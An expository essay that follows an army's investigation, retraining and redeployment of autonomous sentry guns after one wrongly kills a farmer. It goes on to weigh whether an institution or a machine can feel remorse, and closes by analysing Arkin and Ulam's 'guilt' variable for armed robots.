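# Updating autonomous systems after a wrongful death: investigation, retraining and the question of remorse

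## What happens after an autonomous system kills the wrong person

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars and some weapons are autonomous systems. When one of them kills someone it should not have killed, the organisation that runs it can stop it, find out what happened, change it and answer to the people harmed by the death.

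An army guards its fuel depots with sixty identical sentry guns. Each has a camera and a computer that runs a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled pictures to sort images into categories. The classifier gives every person in view a score between 0 and 1 for "carrying a rifle". Under a written rule, if someone is inside the closed strip around the depot between dusk and dawn and scores above 0.90, the gun fires six seconds later unless an operator presses a button to stop it. One operator watches eight screens. Shortly before sunrise, a farmer with a long-handled hoe on his shoulder crosses the strip to open an irrigation gate. He has a permit from the district office, but nobody has entered it in the sentries' digital map. The classifier gives him a score of 0.93, the operator is looking at another screen, and the gun fires.

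Armies are close to facing this. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes US Army guidance of October 2026 that calls for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous "fires" (artillery, rockets and similar weapons) by fiscal year 2028. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) cites growing reports of autonomous weapons already in use on the battlefield.

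### Why the sentry is autonomous and the death wrongful

The sentry is still autonomous even though its operator has an override button. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, and the definition explicitly includes weapons with an override (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The Congressional Research Service explains that the classification depends on the human's role in choosing and attacking the target, and that the machine's sophistication hardly matters.

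The system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon even though the army decided in advance what kind of target it would shoot at. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining such weapons in September 2026. The chair of the talks explained, in a United Nations transcript, that the definition still applies when people set a class of targets and the system picks the individuals within it. "Armed people in the strip" is such a class. No treaty backs the definition yet. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, without agreeing that it would be binding.

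A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that proposes or ranks actions, such as targets, for a person to approve. If the army had connected the same camera and classifier to a screen and left the trigger to a soldier, the score of 0.93 would have been advice. People in the field call a human who must act before the weapon does "in the loop", and one who watches and can intervene "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* applies the second term to weapons like the sentry. Even when the soldier has six seconds with either system, the difference matters, because the autonomous sentry will fire if the soldier looks away for that time, while the decision-support system will do nothing.

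The distinction also determines what investigators must examine. After a strike that rested on software advice, they must ask what the person saw, how long he had and why he agreed. Repairing the software will help only if it changes what the next person does with its output. The Pentagon classes its own AI as advisory, and an official told Bloomberg that it does not select or strike targets by itself, in a story carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The same story reports that the April 2026 targeting doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, so the Pentagon's AI may well not remain advisory.

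In judging such machines, a wrongful death is one that the system's rules, its purpose or the law should have prevented. Lawyers use the term more narrowly, for a civil claim brought by relatives or the estate. The sentry's purpose was to keep armed intruders away from fuel, and the law of war protects civilians from attack, so the farmer's death was wrongful by both standards even though the gun followed its own rules.

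Nobody intended the killing, and every part of the system may have worked as designed. Suppose the army's acceptance test allowed the classifier to score an unarmed person with a long object above 0.90 once in 5,000 sightings, which looks small in a test report, and that each sentry sees two such people a week (herders, surveyors, the army's own workmen). Sixty sentries then make 120 sightings a week, so the fleet will aim at an unarmed person about once every 42 weeks while still meeting its specification.

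The usual safeguards are poorly suited to a death like that. The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, from 2012, listed causes of unintended engagements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons autonomy* quotes the list, including human error, failures of interaction between human and machine, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks. Most of these are faults that somebody can find and fix, but an inspector could take apart the sentry that killed the farmer and find nothing to fix. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires a weapon to end the engagement or get more input from the operator if it cannot keep to its set conditions. This safeguard would not have applied, because the farmer met every condition in the software. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, as Mondaq's *National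 Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, calls the general problem "cross-layer non-compositionality". Parts that work well individually, even those engineers have verified, can form an unsafe system because their assumptions conflict. The sentry's designers assumed that anyone in the strip at night was an intruder, while the district office assumed that a permit was enough to get a man safely across.

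### Stopping, preserving, investigating

The commander must first decide what to do with the other fifty-nine sentries, which run the same software and may shoot another farmer tomorrow. Switching them all off would leave the fuel unguarded. According to the robot survey, no response is safe for all machines in all situations, because a robot that is balancing or carrying a load can do harm by stopping suddenly. Restricting a system is often better than shutting it down. Here, the army could let the sentries keep tracking and sounding alarms while soldiers control the firing.

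Investigators next examine the machine's logs. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, these should identify the software and model versions, the hardware, the task, the relevant observations, the actions the system proposed and those it carried out, the authorisations and interventions, the timing and the outcome. Without synchronised clocks, nobody can tell whether the operator had the alert on his screen for six seconds or two. A hasty emergency fix can also destroy evidence, because overwriting the sentry's memory erases the version of the system that killed the farmer.

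The investigation can begin only after that. The survey lists the steps of the whole response in order: make the situation safe, preserve the evidence, identify technical and organisational causes, correct the system or the procedure, and validate the correction before return to service. It also warns against blaming only the component that produced the last visible error. In the farmer's case that component is the classifier, which is easy to blame. But people also chose 0.90 and gave one operator eight screens, and no office was responsible for adding the district's permits to the map.

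### Four things the army can change

The quickest repair is to change the written rules or code. An engineer opens a file, replaces 0.90 with 0.97, has colleagues review the line and builds a new version. Anyone who can read the file can see what changed, and under the new number the farmer would have lived. It is equally clear that the system will now miss some people who do carry rifles, because they score between 0.90 and 0.97. Software tools increasingly write such edits. Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

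The classifier offers no line to edit. Its behaviour comes from its weights, often millions of numbers that training has set, and none of them stands for "hoe". To change them, engineers collect pictures of people carrying hoes, rakes and pipes, label them correctly, add them to the old pictures and train further. In its simplest form each training step is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

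where $w$ is the whole list of weights, $L$ measures how wrong the classifier is on the labelled pictures, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The computer repeats the step many thousands of times. This is retraining, and its difficulty is that the same weights serve every picture. Pushing the score down for a hoe on a shoulder may push it down for a rifle on a shoulder too. Engineers call such a result a regression, a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

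A third target is the data the system uses while it runs, as distinct from the images it was trained on. Once a clerk enters the farmer's permit, the map shows the strip as open to him at dawn, and the gun doesn't fire, even though its rule and weights haven't changed. This fix is easy and precise, but it doesn't prevent the same mistake the next time a permit isn't entered.

The remaining thing to change is the human procedure around the machine. The army can order the district office to send permits over each evening, give each operator three screens instead of eight, or require a soldier to confirm every shot, which would turn the sentry into an armed decision-support system. The army would make these changes through orders, staffing and training rather than a software update.

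The choice of remedy should follow from the cause, but this is harder than it sounds because the last visible error usually suggests its own remedy. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a loose camera mount, which needs repair and recalibration. A team that retrains the model on every deviation risks teaching it to compensate for a machine that is wearing out. In the farmer's case, retraining the classifier on hoes is useful, but the permits still aren't passed on.

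### Testing, installing and answering to the family

Running the recording of that morning through the new version and scoring the result is a worthwhile first test, but it proves little. *Physical AI* explains that a different action would have led to different observations, so an old recording cannot show how events would have gone. For example, if the new version sounds a siren before firing, no recording shows how the farmer would have reacted to it.

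Fresh trials are better, with the guns disconnected and volunteers carrying tools across a test field. According to the monograph, twenty trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence level that the sentry now errs less than once in 5,000 sightings, the army would need about 15,000 trials without a failure. Waiting to see whether anyone else dies is no substitute, because at 120 sightings a week even an unrepaired fleet has about a 73% chance of getting through three months without another such error.

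How much testing an update needs depends on what it changes. The robot survey treats targeted regression tests as enough for a minor change, but calls for a renewed evaluation of the system if core behaviour or exposure to hazard has changed. It adds that a better average score does not by itself justify releasing an update. Someone with the authority then approves the new version, under rules that vary by country and industry.

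A careful army installs the update in stages. *Physical AI* describes the procedure for a fleet of laboratory robots. A manifest lists everything that must match, from model weights to firmware and supported hardware. The team sets the criteria for success, then updates a small group under supervision while other machines run the old version for comparison. If errors rise, the team stops the rollout and returns the affected machines to the last version that passed. The team also needs to separate results by hardware, because a good average can hide a regression. Sixty sentries might improve on average while ten of them, with lenses scratched by blown sand, get worse.

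After that, the update normally goes to every copy. All sixty sentries run the same files, so the death exposed a weakness in all of them, and updating only one would leave a known hazard in the other fifty-nine. Copying the new files takes minutes. A human offender's reform doesn't spread this way. If a guard shot a farmer and came to see what he had done, only that guard would change. His colleagues would each have to learn the lesson for themselves, and some might not. Copying also spreads mistakes, and a careless update can give sixty guns the same new defect overnight. Even after the files are copied, each camera keeps its own calibration, and the crews need time to learn any new procedure.

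The survey's sequence ends when the machine returns to service and includes no step for telling the farmer's family. They could live beside the repaired sentry for years without hearing that it was updated. Answering to the family is separate work that should begin on the first day, before anyone knows the cause. Someone has to tell them what happened, admit that it was wrong, explain what the army has found and changed, offer compensation, and listen to what they ask for.

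Even if the army does all of this well, four questions remain. The first is whether an organisation's updating of its machines can count as remorse, the pained recognition of having wronged a particular person, or only resembles it from outside. The second is how large the correction should be. A higher threshold might prevent little more than a repeat of the same incident, while an order to hold fire on anyone with a long object could leave the depot open to attack. The third is what an update cannot put right. The farmer's death comes first, and the others take some care to identify. The fourth is who controls the update, since whoever can install a better rule on sixty guns at once can also refuse it, reverse it, or install a worse one.

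## What remorse is, and whether an institution can have it

Remorse is one of several painful ways of looking back on a harm. The mildest is plain regret, which requires only a wish that things had gone otherwise, so anyone who hears about the farmer can regret his death.

People who contributed to a death are in a different position, and the philosopher Bernard Williams explained why with the example of a lorry driver in his essay "Moral Luck". As Sussman (2014) retells it in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, a child darts into the road and is run over by a driver who was sober, attentive and keeping to a safe speed. Nobody can fault the driver, but we still expect him to feel something like self-reproach, which Williams called agent-regret. A bystander may be just as upset but can't feel agent-regret, because he played no part in the death.

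Sussman's title is a fair question. If the driver knows he did nothing wrong, what is he reproaching himself for? One answer is that he understands he wasn't at fault, but he killed a child, and that is now a fact about his life and nobody else's. If he shrugged it off as bad luck, we would think he hadn't taken in what happened.

In the farmer's case, the sentry's operator most resembles the lorry driver. He was watching another of his eight screens, as his job required. The officer who gave him eight screens and whoever chose the figure of 0.90 may have reason to feel guilt, which is worse than agent-regret and includes the belief that one was at fault.

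Remorse is narrower still, because it concerns a particular victim. The philosopher Raimond Gaita gives this account in *Good and Evil*, where he puts remorse at the centre of moral life and ties it to the preciousness of each human being. He calls remorse "a form of the recognition of the reality of others" (quoted in von der Ruhr, *Kant and the language of reason*), and it involves seeing those others as individuals. A guard could feel guilty about breaking the rules of engagement without thinking much about the man he shot. If he feels remorse, he is thinking about that man, who was on his way to open an irrigation gate.

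These distinctions give a working test. Suppose that a human guard had shot the farmer. To count as remorseful, he would have to:

1. acknowledge the wrong, which means accepting that the farmer should not have died;
2. own it, without passing it on to his rifle or his orders;
3. suffer over it;
4. make amends to the people the farmer left behind;
5. change, so that he wouldn't shoot the next man with a hoe.

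He would also have to do these things for the right reason. A guard who does them all because his lawyer advised it isn't remorseful, though the family might never find out.

### The argument for institutional remorse

Institutional remorse is the proposal that an organisation can do the work of remorse by acknowledging a wrong, making amends and reforming. Applied to machines, the argument for it goes like this:

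1. Organisations can be agents, with beliefs and aims of their own.
2. What matters about remorse is what it does.
3. Reviewing the death, compensating the family and retraining the machine do what remorse does.
4. So an organisation can show remorse for what its machine did.

Philosophers including Peter French, from the late 1970s, and Christian List and Philip Pettit, in 2011, have defended the idea that organisations are agents. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, explain it with an invented chemicals firm called Acme. Acme is committed to making a profit and to looking after the environment, and its board votes for a new product on that basis. The directors vote from the firm's point of view and may privately dislike the result. The staff then carry out the plan whether or not they agree with it, and the plan changes if circumstances do. Acme therefore has something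 that works like a belief and something that works like an aim, and nobody who works there has to hold either. Björnsson and Hess explicitly include branches of the military, and an army fits the description well because soldiers often carry out plans they think are bad.

*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues instead that treating corporations as moral agents is a mistake, and that this mistake has made corporate social responsibility ineffective. Björnsson and Hess claim only that if a company can have beliefs and aims, it can also have guilt. They admit that a reader who finds corporate guilt absurd could take that as a reason to reject the idea of corporate agents altogether.

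Even a reader who accepts that institutions can be agents faces a practical difficulty. The farmer died partly because nobody had the job of passing his permit from the district office to the army. The army and the district office may each be an agent, but the two together are not. Each could sincerely blame the other, and then neither would accept responsibility for the mistake.

### Whether the feeling matters

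Even if the army is an agent, it has no nerves, and suffering is on the list of what remorse involves. Björnsson and Hess respond with the rest of the Acme example. A competitor accuses the firm of polluting a river. Acme investigates hurriedly and finds the charge plausible, and its board votes unanimously that the firm is responsible. It reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and begins an expensive process that should end in a clean-up. All of this can happen without any employee believing that Acme did anything wrong. Björnsson and Hess conclude that the firm itself is in a state morally equivalent to guilt.

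They know that this looks too easy, because a calculating firm with no conscience might do the same things to save its reputation. They answer that a commitment can outlive its original motive. Acme may have adopted its policy of owning up for the sake of its image, but if staff now apply the policy simply because the firm caused harm, the response is as direct as most people's. Human beings may well have evolved guilt for strategic reasons too. *Corporate Sincerity* offers a related standard, by which a company is sincere when the values it expresses guide what it says or does. For the army, a good test would be a death that no journalist has heard about. If officers still drive out to the farm, they are following the policy rather than protecting the army's image.

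Pain serves two purposes in remorse, and the reply works better for the first than for the second. The first is to keep a wrongdoer's attention on what he did when other matters compete for it. An organisation can do that with promotions, penalties, written policies and staff assigned to look out for moral problems, and it may do it better than a person would. A rule that is consistently followed protects the farmer's neighbours better than a grieving colonel does, because the colonel is posted elsewhere in the spring and the rule stays in force.

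Pain also matters to the people who are angry. Björnsson and Hess concede that indignation seems to be left unsatisfied unless the guilty party is hurt by recognising what it did. They suggest that disruption can stand in for pain, because an organisation that is changing its values comes into conflict with its own habits and has reason to want that conflict to end. This is the weakest step in their case, because nothing about the disruption has to do with the farmer. Reorganising its permit system will disrupt an army, but so would moving its headquarters.

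The Acme example shows what corporate guilt might look like, but its victim is a river. This is also awkward, because Gaita's remorse needs a particular person, and Björnsson and Hess don't say how a firm would recognise one. An army can keep a file with the farmer's name, age and permit number, but nobody would call that recognition. An officer who sits in the kitchen with the farmer's widow might recognise the farmer. For Björnsson and Hess, the officer's feelings are his own and not the army's, although they agree that an organisation's guilt goes deeper when its members share it. The widow may not care much about the distinction, because she wants to know whether anyone in the army has understood who they killed.

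So the feeling matters little for preventing another death, but a good deal for facing the family. An institution can do four of the five things on the list through its own procedures, if the people who run it want it to, but it depends on its members for the fifth, the suffering.

### Why the law separates repair from admission

The last premise was that review, amends and retraining do what remorse does. Retraining clearly provides the change in behaviour expected of remorse. But engineers can teach a classifier to recognise hoes without anyone acknowledging that the farmer should be alive, and an investigation can establish that the score was 0.93 without anyone taking responsibility for setting the threshold at 0.90. An organisation can also pay the family while refusing to admit fault. American law encourages organisations to make repairs without treating those repairs as a confession.

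Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern what a jury in a US federal court may hear, covers "subsequent remedial measures". These are steps that someone takes after an injury and that would have made it less likely if taken earlier. Under the current wording, which Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence* reproduces, the injured side can't use such a step to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

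Justia's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010) gives the drafting committee's two reasons for the rule. The first is that a repair isn't really an admission, because people also make repairs after pure accidents. An English judge, Baron Bramwell, had already mocked the opposite view in 1869, saying that if the world grows wiser with age, that doesn't prove it used to be foolish. Williams's lorry driver might fit better brakes the week after the accident, and we would learn nothing from that about how he had been driving. The committee didn't think this reason was enough by itself, since a repair is still some evidence of fault. It put more weight on the second reason, that people shouldn't have to fear that making something safer will lose them a lawsuit.

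Courts have applied the principle to repairs, new safety devices, changes in company rules and the dismissal of employees. Retraining a model or raising a threshold should also fall under it. If a driverless car killed a pedestrian and the company retrained its pedestrian detector a month later, the family couldn't use the retraining as evidence that the old detector was defective.

The exceptions are fairly wide. A plaintiff can still use the repair to show who controlled the thing that caused the injury, to show that a precaution was feasible, or to undermine a witness. The drafting committee mentions a 1961 case against Boeing over an alternator shaft that had allegedly caused a crash. The court let the jury hear about the later redesign as evidence that a safer design was possible. But a plaintiff can use the repair to prove control or feasibility only if the defendant disputes them.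 A company that concedes from the start that it could have trained the detector better can usually keep the jury from hearing about the retraining.

Courts also disagree about whether the repair has to be connected with the injury. McQuillan (2023), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, compares two cases. Denise Chlopek lost most of a toe after wearing a cooling device continuously following surgery, and the maker later added a warning against using it for more than twelve hours a day. The appeals court kept the new label out of evidence and called the maker's motive for the change irrelevant. In a 2021 case about hernia mesh, a federal judge in Ohio required a causal connection between the injury and the change, since otherwise a change made ten years later could qualify. McQuillan prefers the Ohio approach.

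This matters more for software than for cooling devices, because a company may update its cars every few weeks for reasons unrelated to any particular crash. Under the approach in Chlopek's case, the rule covers every later update that would have made the crash less likely. Under the Ohio approach, the company is protected only if the update is linked to the crash, so it may first have to say that the two are linked.

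Texas's version of the rule unfortunately protects repair but not written acknowledgement. As *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence* sets it out, the rule also keeps a repair from being used to prove fault, but it makes a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer about a defect admissible to prove the defect. A company that writes to its customers to explain what was wrong with its software therefore creates evidence against itself that it could have avoided by fixing the software quietly.

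An organisation can still apologise, but nobody can infer remorse from a repair, because the law deliberately makes it easy for organisations to make repairs without admitting anything. The third premise holds only if the review and the amends include an admission, which a retrained model can't supply.

### Whether the machine could be sorry

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, builds on Gaita to argue that it makes no sense to ask for remorse from the machine, even though it fired the shot. Sparrow starts with a man called Adam, who must decide whether doctors should go to great lengths to keep his father alive. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Nobody would mind if he let an app work out his mortgage payments, because it doesn't matter who does a sum. But the decision about his father is Adam's own, and if he comes to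 think it was wrong, he will feel remorse for what he decided, whatever the app advised.

Sparrow argues that no decision belongs to a machine in this way. A machine could feel remorse only if we could make sense of the idea that guilt had blighted its life or that forgiveness had transformed it. It would also need a face and body expressive enough for us to tell real remorse from pretence. We normally see remorse in how other people look and behave, rather than inferring it. However much output a machine produces, we can't tell from it whether it matches anything inside. A chatbot can write a moving apology on request, even for something it never did.

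The point about faces and bodies is open to challenge, because a man who is completely paralysed can presumably still feel remorse. This suggests that expression is how other people find out about remorse, not what remorse consists of. Sparrow could reply that we understand the paralysed man because we know the kind of life he has led. That seems right, but it means our understanding depends on his life rather than his face.

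An army doesn't have a face either, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to accept institutional remorse but reject a machine's. If Sparrow's standard is correct, it rules out remorse in armies as well as in autonomous weapons. If we relax the standard and ask only what remorse does, as Björnsson and Hess would, an army may be capable of remorse, but some future machine might be too. Björnsson and Hess anticipate this and ask at what point machines that learn would also become moral agents.

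The sentry meets neither standard, whereas an army that has voted to accept responsibility at least has a position on the death. Nothing in the sentry's classifier or firing rule works like the belief "I killed a man who should have lived", and retraining doesn't add one. Adding a variable named "guilt", as some roboticists have done, wouldn't change that unless the variable were somehow about the farmer.

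### Who is left to blame

If the machine can't answer for the death, somebody else should, but Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that there might be no one. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft knows what it is doing and has its reasons, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

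Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and they can't predict or control what it will do once it learns from experience, so they are no more responsible for its actions than parents are for those of their grown children. The commander looks like a better choice, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, he would be punished for a choice he didn't control. Punishing the machine would require it to suffer in a way that we take seriously, and a robot's lack of oil would not satisfy a grieving relative.

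Sparrow thinks that relatives of dead soldiers have a right to know who was responsible for the deaths and the reasons for them, and that it is wrong to use a weapon that typically makes this impossible.

The argument is strongest for machines more independent than the sentry. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery, and the sentry is closer to those weapons than to the imagined aircraft. People set its threshold, its hours and its six-second delay, and they knew or could have known how often it would score an unarmed man above 0.90. These people can answer for the farmer's death, but responsibility is hard to assign because there are many of them and each did only a little.

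*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's reasoning and argues that autonomous weapons aren't wrong in principle. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose that a person of high enough standing could accept a "blank check" in advance for whatever the machine does. The relatives would then know whom to hold responsible, and punishing the officer would be less unfair because he volunteered. But he can't feel remorse for the farmer's death before it happens, and accepting liability doesn't oblige him to feel it afterwards.

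In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, the legal scholar John Danaher applies the problem to everyday machines such as driverless cars and separates compensation from punishment. Danaher thinks the law can handle compensation by making companies pay regardless of fault or by setting up insurance funds. As for punishment, when something harms people, they look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. Danaher cites experiments in which people punished rule-breakers even at a cost to themselves and matched the penalty to how blameworthy the offender was. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, but they lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. People will then want to punish someone when no one deserves it, which Danaher calls the retribution gap.

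One objection is that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it, so there is no retribution gap. Danaher grants this as a point about justice, but people still want a culprit. They may settle for a scapegoat, such as an engineer who was only slightly to blame, or lose faith in courts that can't identify a culprit. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) tries to discredit the kind of moral instinct that the wish for retribution relies on. Even if the argument succeeds, it may not help a bereaved family much in the first year. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) still lists open questions about the public's desire to punish AI.

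An institution's remorse might fill the gap Danaher describes. Björnsson and Hess observe that indignation tends to soften when the offender expresses guilt and a willingness to change, so people might be less angry at a company that properly accepted responsibility for a death. Danaher doubts that people accept an organisation in the offender's role. After the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers punished and wasn't content with fines for the banks. That is one example, and the banks that paid fines hadn't necessarily admitted much, so it doesn't rule out that people would respond better to a fuller apology.

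Organisations may also be tempted to let the robot take the blame instead. Danaher describes studies in which people held a delivery robot more responsible the more autonomous it was, and another in which people held robots more responsible the more human the robots looked. Acting independently or looking human doesn't make a robot guilty, but a manufacturer could design a robot to do both. If that robot then apologised to the family in a human voice, it might divert anger that the manufacturer deserved.

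## Guilt as a control variable: Arkin and Ulam's ethical adaptor

Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, put a variable named "guilt" into the software of a simulated armed robot. They presented the work in *An ethical adaptor* (2009), at the end of a three-year project for the US Army Research Office. During a mission, the adaptor adds to this variable when a strike does more harm than the software predicted. As the total rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive.

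In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner make clear that "guilt" means the value of a variable, and that the robot experiences nothing like a person's guilt. The adaptor is worth studying as a control system because it shows how much of guilt's function a variable can serve.

### The governor

The adaptor deals with what happens after a shot. Another component, the ethical governor, can veto a shot before it is fired. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin named the governor after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits.

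When the controller proposes to fire, the governor runs a fixed series of checks. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty, and firing must not violate any prohibition. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and each is a short logical formula, such as "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark". At least one obligation to fire must also apply, because Arkin didn't think permission to kill was reason enough to do it. The governor then searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If even that combination would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the robot holds its fire.

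In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft detects enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it is allowed to attack. The controller proposes a strike, but the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks it and reports the reason to the human commander. The scenario is loosely based on a real case from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

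All of this depends on accurate sensor data. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* points out that a robot may behave unethically if its ethical reasoning starts from incorrect inputs. The sentry that shot the farmer mistook him for a man with a rifle, so a governor inside it would have applied its rules to an armed man and let the gun fire. Arkin and colleagues assume that machines will eventually tell fighters from civilians better than people can, but they concede that machines could not yet do so in most situations when they wrote.

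### How the total rises

After each engagement the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors, reports from soldiers on the ground and any other intelligence. The adaptor compares the result with the estimate that the governor made before the shot. It does this for three kinds of harm: noncombatant casualties, casualties on the robot's own side, and damage to civilian buildings. Guilt increases only if, for some kind of harm $i$,

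$$d_i - \hat{d}_i > t_i$$

where $d_i$ is the observed harm, $\hat{d}_i$ is the predicted harm and $t_i$ is a tolerance. If the designers set the tolerance for civilian casualties at zero, one more casualty than predicted is enough.

The size of the increase comes from a model of human guilt that Smits and De Boeck published in a psychology journal in 2003. Their model gives the probability $P_{ij}$ that person $i$ feels guilty in situation $j$:

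$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = a_j(\beta_j - \theta_i), \qquad \beta_j = \sum_k \sigma_k \beta_{jk} + \tau$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the situation's power to make people feel guilty, $\theta_i$ is the person's threshold for guilt, and $a_j$ is a weight for the situation. The situation's power is a weighted sum of its features $\beta_{jk}$, plus a constant $\tau$. Someone whose threshold equals that power has an even chance of feeling guilty.

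Arkin and Ulam kept the right-hand side of the first equation and dropped the probability:

$$\text{Guilt}_{ij} = a_j(\beta_j - \theta_i)$$

The adaptor treats what had been the chance of feeling guilty as an amount of guilt and adds it to the running total, $V_{\text{guilt}}$. The threshold $\theta_i$ is now a setting that each robot receives at the start of a mission, and $\tau$ comes from the operator's input. The weight $a_j$ depends on the mission's military necessity. In the test scenarios it was 1 for low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same deaths produced half as much guilt on a high-necessity mission as on a low-necessity one.

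Operators and other friendly personnel can also raise the robot's guilt total by criticising its actions. The design does not provide for criticism from the people the robot harmed.

Each class of weapon has its own cut-off, which is lower for the more destructive classes. Once the total passes a cut-off, that class stays off for the rest of the mission. Above all the cut-offs is a maximum that disarms the robot completely:

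$$\text{IF } V_{\text{guilt}} > \text{Max}_{\text{guilt}} \text{ THEN } P_{\text{l-ethical}} = \varnothing$$

The robot now has no lethal actions open to it. The guilt total can't fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. A disarmed robot can stay in the field for reconnaissance, but it doesn't get its weapons back until people have completed an after-action review, a structured discussion of what they had planned, what happened, why, and what to change.

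Arkin and Ulam also intended the review to change the robot. It would examine what caused the guilt and could add prohibitions to the governor's list, so a robot that had bombed too close to a market might have a rule against doing so on its next mission. They designed this reflective part of the adaptor but hadn't built it. The working prototype could therefore restrain a robot for the rest of a mission, but the robot couldn't learn from what it had done, and restraint is a small part of what people expect of someone who feels remorse.

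### The simulated patrol

In the main demonstration, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two zones where it may attack enemy fighters. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The mission is of medium importance, and the maximum guilt level is 100.

In the first zone, the helicopter predicts no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings, and bombs an enemy unit. Soldiers nearby discover that the bomb has killed two noncombatants, and the robot's sensors show a badly damaged civilian building. The adaptor treats each outcome as an underestimate of one magnitude and calculates as follows.

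| What the adaptor counts | Weight | First strike | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what military necessity allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The points come to 77, and multiplying by 0.75 gives 57.75. (The published sum includes zero times infinity, which is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, but the program evidently treats it as zero.) Because 57.75 is above the cut-off for the bombs, the adaptor switches them off and the patrol continues. In the second zone the helicopter has to use a Hellfire missile instead. The missile kills more noncombatants than predicted, the total reaches the maximum, and the adaptor switches off every weapon.

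Arkin and colleagues warn that they chose all these numbers arbitrarily, so it would be unfair to read a policy into them. But with these weights, "guilt" mostly measures how badly the software forecast the damage. The two deaths themselves contribute 2 of the 77 points, and the other 75 come from the gap between the prediction and the outcome.

### An adaptor on the sentry

Suppose the army had fitted the sentry with an adaptor using the same weights and the same maximum of 100, set for a medium-importance mission. The sentry predicts no civilian casualties and fires at the farmer. It can assess the damage only with the camera and classifier that have just given the farmer's hoe a score of 0.93. By its own measurements, it has shot an armed intruder and caused no civilian casualties, as predicted, so its guilt value stays at zero.

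The total moves only when a soldier walks over and reports a dead civilian. (In the simulated patrol, too, it was soldiers who found the bodies.) The adaptor then adds

$$0.75 \times [(1 \times 1) + (1 \times 50)] = 38.25$$

The sentry has one weapon and the maximum is 100, so it stays armed. A second such death would bring the total to 76.5, and only a third, at 114.75, would disarm it. Each robot keeps its own total, so the other fifty-nine sentries would be at zero. At the error rate assumed earlier, a given sentry makes this mistake about once in 48 years, so the sentries could kill a farmer most years without any of them reaching the limit.

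The army could set the maximum so low that one unexpected civilian death disarms the gun, but it would then hardly need the formula, because a rule to stop firing and call an officer after any such death would do the same job. The formula is useful only if the army wants to allow the robot more than one such death.

### What the total leaves out

The adaptor adds no guilt for a death that the software predicted and the governor accepted. In another of the Georgia Tech simulations, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor finds a release point that spares both buildings but may kill someone in the taxi, and allows the strike. If the governor predicted one civilian death and one person dies, the difference is zero and so is the guilt. If two people die, the adaptor counts both, and with the weights above the total rises by 39 (taking one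 extra death as one magnitude). An operator could still add guilt by criticising the strike, but the robot's own assessment wouldn't prompt him to.

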